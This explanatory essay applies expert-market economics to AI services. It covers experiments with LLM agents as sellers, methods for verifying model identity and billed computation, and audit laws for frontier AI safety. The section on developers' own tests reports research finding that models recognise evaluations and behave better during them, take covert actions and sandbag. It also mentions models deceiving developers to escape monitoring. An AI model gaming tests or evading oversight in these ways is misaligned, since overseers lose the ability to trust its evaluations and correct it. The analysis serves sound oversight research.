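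Verifiability looks better here than in the first table. Among competing sellers it raised efficiency from 13% to 34%. When buyers could also recognise the sellers, it raised efficiency from 14% to 46% and cut undertreatment from 64% to 36%. The 2011 paper calls the effect of verifiability minor at best. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* compares its own results with the same four competitive markets and calls the improvement strong and consistent. The disagreement is mostly about which markets to look at. The competitive markets are the closer comparison for frontier AI, because its buyers can usually choose among several sellers and know them by name. Even in the competitive market with the highest efficiency, verifiability without liability left more than half of the possible gains unrealised.

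### The same game with AI players

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei repeated the game in 2025 with large language models as sellers, buyers or both. He kept the same costs and values, and had four sellers compete for four buyers in a single round. The model was the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One sentence in the instructions told sellers in one group to maximise their own earnings, in a second to maximise the total earnings of both sides, and in a third to care only about fairness. A fourth group received no objective.

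Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of objective and market rules, with AI models as both buyers and sellers. Every buyer visited a seller when there was liability, but none did without it, whether or not treatments were verifiable. Without liability, sellers' prices were generally too high to be worth the risk, but buyers also refused some good offers. Under verifiability, sellers with the objective of maximising total earnings posted equal-markup prices of 4 and 8 and would have treated everyone honestly. Buyers still stayed away because they could not see that objective and did not assume that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating would be honest.

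People trusted each other more. Erlei recruited about 300 sellers and 300 buyers online in the United States. About two thirds of the buyers visited a seller when there was no liability, with or without verifiability, and about 80% did so when there was. Efficiency was 61% with neither condition, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. (These figures are not comparable with those of 2011. Erlei counts the money that buyers receive for staying out, so a market without any trade would score about 27%.)

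Verifiability brought no clear gain, even though about half of the sellers' price lists under it had equal markups, compared with 4% in the single-seller market of 2011. Roughly 30% of sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer under each set of rules, so equal markups did not make everyone honest. But most sellers were already honest with neither condition in force, so verifiability had less dishonesty to reduce.

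Erlei then tested how human buyers responded to AI sellers instructed to maximise a human owner's earnings. With neither liability nor verifiability, between 44% and 50% of buyers visited an AI seller, compared with 66% who visited a human one. Under liability the gap disappeared, with 77% or 78% visiting either type of seller.

The AI sellers also showed how equal-markup prices can mislead buyers. In one version, Erlei added 300 records of people's earlier choices to the AI's instructions. Under verifiability, the AI then posted prices of 4 and 8 instead of 4 and 7, which equalised its markups. Two thirds of the buyers visited it, as many as visited human sellers. It gave all of them the cheap treatment, although treating them honestly would have earned it the same profit. Four buyers together earned about 4.8 in this market, compared with the 6.4 they could have had by staying out. They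 lost money by relying on the standard model's assumption that sellers with equal markups treat buyers honestly.

### Disclosing the seller's objective

In the last part of the study, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI model, and a large majority did. In half of the markets, they could also choose its objective, and in the other half the objective was always to maximise the seller's own earnings. Self-interest and maximising total earnings were the most popular choices, and about 20% chose fairness. One group of buyers saw which objective each seller had chosen, and another did not.

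With neither liability nor verifiability in force, disclosing the AI sellers' objectives raised the share of buyers who visited a seller from 66% to 80%, and efficiency from 52% to 74%. Under verifiability, disclosure raised efficiency from 52% to 72%. Buyers who could see the objectives moved from self-interested models to those that maximised total earnings. With neither condition in force, the self-interested models' share of buyers fell from 53% to 11%, while the share of those that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Where every AI seller was self-interested, disclosure instead reduced visits from 70% to 56%.

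Unlike a verifiable treatment or outcome, a disclosed objective lets a buyer predict how the seller will choose before the seller acts. In the experiment, the disclosure was certain to be true because the experimenter supplied it. Erlei points out that without regulation, buyers would probably disregard such announcements, since a self-interested seller would also claim to be generous. Sellers also had a reason not to disclose, because without liability or verifiability they earned most when the AI was self-interested and buyers did not know it.

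The size of the gain is also uncertain because the sellers chose their AI's objective without knowing that buyers might see it. Sellers who expected disclosure might choose generous objectives more often, which would make honest sellers easier to find. They might also look for objectives that sound generous but still permit overcharging, such as maximising total earnings, since overcharging doesn't change the total.

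### The 2026 follow-up

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, by Erlei and Lukas Meub, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In the single-round markets, every buyer again took part when sellers were liable. With neither liability nor verifiability, buyers visited only the sellers that maximised total earnings, and those sellers charged so little that they lost money.

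Under verifiability, the newer model behaved differently from the older one, but not as theory recommends. Sellers without an objective posted average prices of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, which gave them a larger profit on the cheap treatment, and every buyer visited them. Self-interested sellers posted 5 and 9, with equal markups, and no buyer came. The buyers seem to have considered how high the prices were and ignored the incentives they gave the seller. A buyer who pays 4 and always gets the cheap treatment gains 1 on average, less than he would get by staying out.

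Low participation was mostly not a lasting problem in the longer markets. Sellers lowered their prices over the first few rounds, and in the markets with self-interested sellers and neither liability nor verifiability, nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth. Those sellers undertreated almost every major problem, yet the buyers kept returning. Being able to recognise a seller sometimes helped the buyers and sometimes hurt them, and verifiability brought no consistent improvement. Sellers instructed to care about fairness or total earnings rarely undertreated anyone. The authors conclude that the seller's objective mattered more than these rules, though they did not test liability in the longer markets because it had already worked in the short ones.

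The paper's efficiency estimates deserve less weight than these patterns of behaviour. It reports that AI markets were often more efficient than the human ones of 2011, but the two scales differ because an AI seller without customers received nothing, while a human one received 1.6. If everyone traded and sellers undertreated every major problem, the AI market would score about 32% and the human market below zero. Some of the reported incomes are also hard to reconcile with the reported behaviour. If half of all problems are major and sellers undertreat all of them, a group should earn at most about 12 per round on average, but the paper reports about 15 for one such market.

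### From students and prompts to firms

Software enforced both conditions perfectly in these experiments, so no buyer had to prove a failure in court and no seller could dispute one. The liability results therefore show what happens when sellers cannot undertreat, but not whether the law can prevent undertreatment, a reservation Dulleck and colleagues also make. Buyers also knew at once whether their problem was solved. Users of AI often don't, so they would be slower to leave a seller who undertreats them.

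Perfect diagnosis may also have made liability look more effective than it is. A doctor who is unsure what a patient needs, and who can be sued for doing too little, has a reason to do too much. The 2011 paper suggests this as one reason overtreatment seems to be a major problem in medicine but was so rare in the laboratory. The other reasons it gives are that outsiders often set the prices of medical care and that insurers pay most of the bill. An AI developer that was liable for failures it could not predict might similarly provide more computation or more refusals than its customers need.

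It is less clear how far the failure of verifiability would carry over to firms. Verifiability might work better among firms than among students, because firms have accountants who know the margin on each product, and firms are unlikely to overtreat a customer out of envy. But firms may also lack the scruples that kept some students honest when nothing else did. If so, a market with neither condition would do worse than the laboratory markets did. None of the experiments described here used firms as sellers, so they can't show which effect is larger.

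Studies of working professionals confirm that markups matter. The 2011 paper cites research on Japanese doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe, which found that their prescriptions respond to differences in markup even after accounting for the patient's health. Professionals also cheat, as the taxi drivers in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review did. Some evidence suggests that public reputation may be more effective than the private reputation that students could build. Erlei cites a field experiment on repair prices in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but letting them diagnose the problem themselves did not.

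The results of the simulations with AI players apply more narrowly. Forty runs of one model with the same instructions are closer to one seller asked forty times than to forty independent sellers. The results also depend on the model. Under verifiability, buyers played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every offer, while those played by GPT-5.1 accepted some bad ones. Adding one sentence about fairness to the instructions made a cheating seller mostly honest, but the seller's owner could remove that sentence just as easily. These studies are therefore more informative about AI agents that buy and sell on someone's behalf than about AI developers, where people decide prices and safety spending.

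## Verifying which model and how much computation a buyer received

In the laboratory markets, software enforced verifiability. For an AI service to be verifiable, a buyer would need proof that the provider ran the model the buyer paid for and did the amount of computation it billed for. The proof would not have to show that the computation was necessary or the answer correct.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways a provider can deliver less than it advertises: using a smaller model, lowering numerical precision, skipping layers, shortening conversations, reducing the reasoning budget and returning old answers to new questions. Each saves the provider money and, if done only occasionally, leaves no visible trace in the text.

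### A different model under the same name

A provider can run a smaller model than the one it advertises, or compress the advertised one. This compression, called quantization, stores the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect either practice from outside.

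They first trained classifiers to tell a model's text from its compressed version's text. Across four models, each compressed in two ways, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same method had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time.

Another method, model equality testing, compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model and estimates whether both could have come from the same model. With smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger ones, but only if the provider used the compressed version often. When one answer in five came from the compressed version, the detection rate fell to about 5%, which is also the test's false positive rate for honest providers.

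Exam scores were also little help in detecting substitutions. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A buyer may not lose much when the difference is that small, although compression lowered a smaller Llama model's score on mathematics problems from 20% to 15%.

The best signal came from log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each possible next token. They shift even when a provider only compresses the model. But they also vary a little between machines running the advertised model, and some providers don't release them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface gave log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's gave none.

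The clearest evidence of substitution in a real market concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it, and 187 academic papers that had used them. The researchers audited three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions to a model and matches the answers to a database of known models. Of 24 listings, 11 matched a model other than the one on sale. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a much smaller open model. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same family, so not every mismatch would have saved the reseller money. Some mismatches may also be errors by the tool. In a trial where the researchers knew which model each service was running, it missed 5% of substitutions and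 wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. Model equality testing missed 19% of substitutions in the same trial.

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee the expected service. At all three resellers, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The researchers could not establish why.

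All these tests need a trusted reference. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a reference copy, but the only reference for a closed model is the developer's own service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives that service as an example of a reference for its test, which needs at most a few hundred tokens of output. A test that uses the developer's service as its reference can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer.

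A buyer can at least check whether a developer's service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for shifts in the probabilities of a single output token, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the returned text. But a detected change may be an improvement, and a model that the developer compressed before the first test will show no change.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a different model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) treats a compressed version as the same model, whereas *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) includes compression among the changes it tries to detect. A model's name doesn't specify its numerical precision, so buyers can't prove that they received the wrong version unless the seller specified exactly which version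 it would provide.

### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models now reason at length before they answer, and most large providers show the user only a summary of that reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI bills the hidden reasoning tokens as output and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to inflate the token count. A provider can report tokens that the model never produced, which is overcharging. It can also pad the reasoning with irrelevant text, which is closer to overtreatment because the provider does the extra work.

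Researchers have proposed audits for both. *CoIn* (2025) has the provider commit to its hidden tokens so that a third party can check how many there are and whether they are relevant to the answer. Another method estimates how much reasoning a question and its answer would normally need, and flags bills far from that estimate. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that providers can defeat audits that rely on the provider's own evidence, in one case with average inflation of 1,469%. They conclude that honest billing requires evidence the provider does not control.

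Charging by the character instead of the token would solve part of the problem. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a provider would then have no reason to misreport how a text splits into tokens, because the user can count the characters. The profit margin would vary from token to token, since a long token costs about as much to produce as a short one but earns more. The provider could still set the price to keep its average margin the same. This works only for visible text, because users can't count the characters in reasoning they never see.

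### When a router chooses the model

Some providers use a router, a program that chooses the model or setting for each question. Like a mechanic, such a provider both decides what the buyer needs and supplies it. If it promises only a suitable model, it can send a hard question to its cheapest model without breaking an explicit promise. The substitution tests are then useless because the buyer has no named model to test against.

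Such a service could still meet the verifiability condition if each answer came with a receipt proving which model ran and how many tokens it produced. With equal markups, the provider would then have no reason to choose badly. Some routing platforms already disclose where they send questions, so Zhang and colleagues excluded them from their audit of resellers. Disclosure is weaker than such a receipt because the buyer has to trust the platform.

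Verification could also cover the settings that govern the choice. In Song's design, the provider seals its hidden instructions and other settings in advance, and each proof shows that the provider used them. This would prevent a provider from quietly reducing the reasoning effort when its chips are busy. But the provider could choose settings that allow little reasoning from the start, and the design explicitly doesn't cover a model that cuts its own reasoning short.

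### Hardware attestation

The chip can supply evidence that the provider doesn't control. Some recent processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't inspect or alter, and can prove to an outsider which program is running there. This proof is called attestation.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the provider loads the software and the model, the system computes a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. The chip signs the hash. The user's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the user sends the question over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the provider can't divert it to another model. The protected software can also count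 the tokens and sign the total.

The user has to know what the hash stands for, so Cai and colleagues say that parts of the serving software would have to be open source and that someone would have to distribute or verify the model hashes. The developer of a closed model could publish a hash without revealing the weights. Users could then confirm that they all receive the same model, but not its size or how the developer trained it.

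Attestation doesn't slow a model much. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. With a single request, it reduced them by 15%, and the first token arrived 9% to 16% later.

The buyer must still trust the chip maker. Song objects that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Song also objects that the method ties the service to particular Nvidia chips, excluding Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Developers have other reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect the company's weights and its users' data.

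### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Inference means running a model to produce an answer. A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that shows, by mathematics alone, that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. It then runs the model and records every intermediate number. Most of these come from multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A procedure called sumcheck can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. In each round the verifier picks a random number and the provider must give an answer consistent with its previous one. A provider that started from a false total will almost certainly fail.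 For steps that are not simple sums, the provider shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table of correct pairs. Finally, it opens the commitment at selected points to show that it used the committed weights. A hash of the earlier steps usually replaces the verifier's random numbers, so the provider can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Such proofs have become much cheaper, but they still cost far more than the answer itself. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, after a 39-minute setup that serves about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic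 creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents.

| | Attestation | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the model in the test | 8 billion | 400 billion | 32 billion |
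| Cost relative to running the model | 3% to 16% slower | 72 to 94 times as much chip time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of one proof | A short signed message | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | Negligible | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

Because Sable's proofs leak some information, about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends it only for open-weight models.

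Another obstacle, besides price, is that both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services use rounded decimals and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number version at every token. A provider would have to serve that version or accept a looser check. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation contains. Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a valid shorter reply, so it doesn't detect this form of undertreatment.

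Checking only random parts of the work takes much less computation than proving all of it, but gives less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one such protocol, in which the provider seals its record of a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof for a model of similar size took 388 seconds. Song's system, which also relies on samples, works with the calculations that commercial services perform, but its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the work on a response. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is 6.6 times the work. Song is an independent researcher and ran the main tests on small models.

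Auditors can also check a random sample of questions. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary user, and the method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of questions. If every check were infallible, 44 questions would give a 99% chance of catching a provider that cheated on 10%. If the provider cheated on only 1%, the auditor would need 459. Random checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a provider saves one cent each time it cheats and auditors check one question in a thousand, the penalty for each detected case must exceed $10 to make cheating unprofitable.

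How much a buyer can verify therefore depends on whether the model's weights are open. If he rents an open-weight model, he can compare the service with his own copy, choose a host that offers attestation, or in some cases pay for a proof. If he uses a closed frontier model, he needs the developer's cooperation. Ticong notes that Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

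### Equal markups when costs are private

Even if every bill came with a perfect proof, honesty would still depend on equal markups, which buyers can't check without knowing the provider's costs. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li and Ouyang, 2016) shows that the equal-markup rule fails when costs are private, because prices that equalise markups for one type of seller don't equalise them for another.

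In the worked example, prices of 6 and 10 earn the seller 4 on either treatment. A more efficient seller who provides the costly treatment for 5 instead of 6 would earn 5 on it at the same prices, and would overtreat. A seller whose cost is 7 would earn 3 on it, and would undertreat. The efficient seller could try to prove her honesty by cutting the higher price to 9, which would equalise her markups. But a seller with the original costs could post the same prices and profit from undertreatment, and the buyer could not tell the two apart by their prices.

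The problem is worse for AI because a provider's costs change with demand. In the attestation test by Cai and colleagues, an unprotected chip produced 117 tokens a second for one user and 971 in total for 64 users at once, so the chip's cost per token fell to about an eighth. If busy chips only halved both costs in the worked example, the seller would earn 5 on the cheap treatment and 7 on the costly one. Buyers can estimate the cost of an open-weight model by renting the same chips, as Solberg did to price a proof, but they can't do this for a closed model.

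Li and Ouyang still find verification worthwhile when sellers are also liable. In their model, as in Kim's, the costly treatment costs more than the average buyer would gain from a repair. Under liability alone, the buyer keeps the seller honest by sometimes refusing the costly treatment. If a minor problem would cost him 2 and a major one 10, he accepts that treatment only one time in five, so most major problems go unrepaired. When treatments are verifiable too, he accepts more often. Some sellers may overtreat, but they then charge so little for the costly treatment that he always accepts it, and the additional repairs are worth more than what is wasted on unnecessary treatment. A proof of inference on its own would provide verifiability without liability, a case the paper does not examine.

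### Subscriptions and per-token prices

Neither of the two common ways to charge for AI gives equal markups. In the earlier example from *Test-Time Compute Games*, the high setting costs 75 cents more than the low one and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. The extra cost is worth it to a user who values each point at five cents, but not to one who values it at two cents.

| Value of a point of accuracy | Efficient setting | Provider's choice with a margin on each token | Provider's choice with a flat subscription |
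|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Low | High | Low |
| 5 cents | High | High | Low |

The per-token provider overtreats the first user, and the subscription provider undertreats the second. Neither pricing scheme gives the provider a reason to find out which user it is serving. The fear of losing customers limits both practices only if customers notice them, and a subscriber who receives a wrong answer may blame the difficulty of the question.

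How verification helps depends on the pricing plan. With per-token prices, it would prevent the provider from billing for tokens it never produced, but not from producing too many. With a subscription, the provider has no bill to inflate, though inflated token counts could exhaust a usage limit sooner if the plan has one. Verification would let the provider promise subscribers specific terms, such as a named model with a minimum amount of reasoning per question, and the provider could then no longer save money by going below that minimum. But the buyer would have to decide how much reasoning to ask for, and he lacks the expertise to do so. Payment by result would avoid this problem where the buyer can check the result.

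### The same model, safe or not

Proof of a model's identity can help with auditing and regulation as well as billing. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered it technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running, and noted that users and auditors could then check that it is the version outsiders evaluated. Infobae reports that Anthropic also suggests FlashProve could help regulators who want to allow only approved models.

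In both uses, the proof is only as reassuring as the evaluation it refers to. It shows only that an answer was computed from the committed weights. If the evaluators missed a dangerous disposition in the model, the proof will still be valid, and the customer will receive a model with that disposition.

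## Verifying the safety work behind a model

To get a model that won't mislead its staff, a hospital needs proof of which model it received and evidence about the safety work behind it. Evidence of effort covers the tests the developer ran, the number of people who worked on safety and the safeguards they built, while evidence of the result covers the dispositions the model ended up with. The verifiability condition requires proof of effort, because safety work is the treatment here, whereas liability requires proof of the result.

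An outsider with access to a developer's records can confirm that the developer did the safety work, much as an inspector can confirm that a garage replaced an engine. It is harder to confirm that the resulting model is safe, because the tests may have been unable to reveal a dangerous disposition.

### What developers can learn from their own tests

Proposition 1 assumes perfect diagnosis, which for safety work means testing the model to find out what protection it needs. Unlike an engine, which runs the same way whether or not a mechanic is watching, recent AI models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it.

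In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. For one of the models, o3, the training cut the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often identified the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising tests.

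The researchers could see this awareness only because the models reasoned in readable text before acting. That source of evidence may be weakening. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Without readable reasoning, testers will struggle more to tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised the test.

If one model in ten has a dangerous disposition, tests detect it 80% of the time, and safe models always pass, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If models recognise most of the tests and the detection rate falls to 20%, that chance rises to about 8%, only slightly below the 10% before testing. A developer that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which figure applies to its model.

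A developer can therefore sell a dangerous model while honestly believing it to be safe, and equal markups do nothing to correct that mistake.

### Paying for diagnosis

Even when testing works, a developer needs a reason to pay for it. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets*, study an expert whose diagnosis takes effort. They show that equal markups, which make the expert honest about what she knows, can also remove her incentive to diagnose the problem at all.

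In their model, the expert sometimes recognises the buyer's problem at once. Otherwise, she can pay a cost k to identify it. This cost varies from buyer to buyer, and nobody else can see what it is or whether she paid it. Everyone can see which treatment she provides. If the treatment was wrong, the buyer can prove it with some probability, and the expert then pays damages.

In the worked example from the earlier sections, the treatments cost 2 and 6, so a seller who charges 6 and 10 earns 4 on either one. If diagnosis costs her 1, she earns 3 by diagnosing and 4 by guessing, so she guesses. Even the better guess, always providing the costly treatment, wastes 2 per buyer on average. Diagnosis is therefore worthwhile whenever its cost, k, is below 2, but a seller with equal markups never diagnoses.

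Making her liable for undertreatment does not help if the markups stay equal. She can give everyone the costly treatment without diagnosing anyone, still earn 4, and never owe damages. Combining liability with a flat price works in this example. Suppose she charges 8 for either treatment and expects to pay damages of 8 for each buyer she undertreats.

| What the seller does | Average profit without liability | Average profit with liability |
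|---|---|---|
| Always provides the cheap treatment | 6 | 2 |
| Always provides the costly treatment | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnoses, then provides the right treatment | 4 − k | 4 − k |

Without liability, she gives everyone the cheap treatment. With it, she diagnoses whenever k is below 2, which is exactly when diagnosis is worthwhile.

The expected damages of 8 are an average over all failures, including those that nobody can prove. If buyers can prove half of the failures, the damages in each proven case must be 16, which is more than the 10 the buyer lost. If they can prove only one in ten, the damages must be 80. Chen and colleagues therefore find that the best damages are sometimes punitive, meaning greater than the harm.

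Their general condition is h(1 − h)(αᵤDᵤ + αₒDₒ) = k*. h is again the probability of a major problem, and k* is the highest cost at which diagnosis is worthwhile. Dᵤ and Dₒ are the damages for undertreatment and overtreatment, and αᵤ and αₒ are the chances of proving each. In the example, Dₒ is zero and the condition becomes ¼ × 8 = 2.

When a single seller sets the prices, damages that meet this condition are enough. When sellers compete, the price must also stay high enough to pay for diagnosis, and competition can push it too low. Buyers pay the higher price even when the seller recognises their problem at once. If that is usually the case, buyers prefer a lower price and accept that the seller will occasionally guess. The prospect of compensation strengthens this preference, because a buyer who expects damages has less reason to pay for care.

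In a numerical example from Chen and colleagues, diagnosis is worthwhile up to a cost of 25. If the expert immediately recognises one problem in five, a suitable damages rule leads her to diagnose whenever it is worthwhile. If she immediately recognises four in five, no damages rule achieves this, and under the best one she diagnoses only when the cost is below about 6.4.

The paper proposes that a regulator either set minimum prices or forbid the expert to turn buyers away after seeing them. Either remedy can restore full efficiency if damages are set correctly. But for a pure credence good, where the chance of proving a wrong treatment approaches zero, the expert diagnoses too little even under the best rule.

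Much of this applies to safety testing. If customers can't judge a developer's tests, the developer earns the same revenue from a lightly tested model as from a thoroughly tested one, and light testing saves money and time. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition already pushes AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. If the analysis of competing experts holds for AI, a developer with market power could have a stronger reason to test than one in a price war, though its customers would pay more.

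The comparison also has limits. A developer can spread the cost of one test over millions of users, so the cost per user may be small and the delay to a release may matter more. More seriously, Chen and colleagues assume that an expert who pays for a diagnosis learns the truth. Damages can give a developer a reason to run the tests it has, and perhaps to invest in better ones, but not the ability to find a disposition that no existing test detects. Hidden dispositions are also close to the pure credence case, in which experts diagnose too little even under the best rule on damages.

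### What developers report about themselves

Most of what buyers know about safety work comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The developer usually chooses the tests, pays for them and decides what to include. A system card can therefore describe extensive safety work, but readers have to trust that the description is accurate.

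According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), recent laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly rely on this kind of self-reporting. They require developers to assess their risks and publish the results in documents such as system cards and incident reports. Kierans and colleagues observe that this leaves verification largely to the developers or to outside evaluators contracted to test the finished product.

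Records of effort can be useful when they are detailed enough, as in aviation. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life, and regulators audit those records. Aviation engineers can trace a safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, where a disposition may depend on billions of weights, so auditors would learn less about the model's behavior from equally complete records.

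Records can also hide a problem that everyone would prefer not to see. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found formal compliance procedures alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could similarly complete every test on its list but leave the test most likely to delay a release off that list.

### Outside checks in law

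Four laws now provide for someone other than the developer to check its work, or regulate those who do so.

| | What the outsider checks | Who chooses and pays the outsider | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 | A model's risks, if the developer wants an assessment | Usually the developer | The assessor can lose its state designation |
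| California AB 1405 | Internal controls that state law makes necessary | Usually the company under audit | The auditor can lose its registration |
| EU AI Act | Compliance with the Act, and large-scale risks | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, any such developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the largest fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

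A summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state. The audit measures the developer against its "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as the developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes this framework itself, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer ran every test it had promised, even if it had promised too few.

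This still improves on a system card, because someone other than the developer has looked at the records. It gives the public better evidence of the safety work the developer did, but only indirect evidence of whether that work made the model safe.

SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. In an earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly, these included cases where a model, outside a test, deceived its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increased catastrophic risk. Such a report would be direct evidence about the model's disposition to deceive, but the developer could file it only after the model had acted on that disposition and the developer had noticed.

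That version defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a duty that begins with deployment would not cover a model the developer uses only internally. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. The final text of one, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Assessing a model's risks is closer to checking the result of safety work than auditing internal procedures would be. But the law does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend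 on the findings. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and funding sources, but the law doesn't require it to publish what it found about a particular model.

The state can suspend or end an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest, false statements in its reports or departures from proper standards. The state does not endorse any model that an organisation has assessed. An earlier version of the law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, would have given developers of certified models some protection in court, but the final law omits this protection.

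The companion law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling an audit of the AI controls that California law requires must be registered with the state from January 2029. Auditors must give the company a report of their findings, including any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. Requiring them to report these gaps would prevent them from presenting a brief look at selected documents as a full inspection. However, the law itself doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

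AB 1405 also has detailed rules on auditor independence. Auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, though they may accept reasonable fees from the company they audit. Someone who had a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months may not work on its audit. An auditor may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage leniency towards a possible future employer.

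The state may investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint. It can remove the auditor from the registry, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct, who may be best placed to notice it. But it doesn't provide for the state to routinely repeat a sample of audits.

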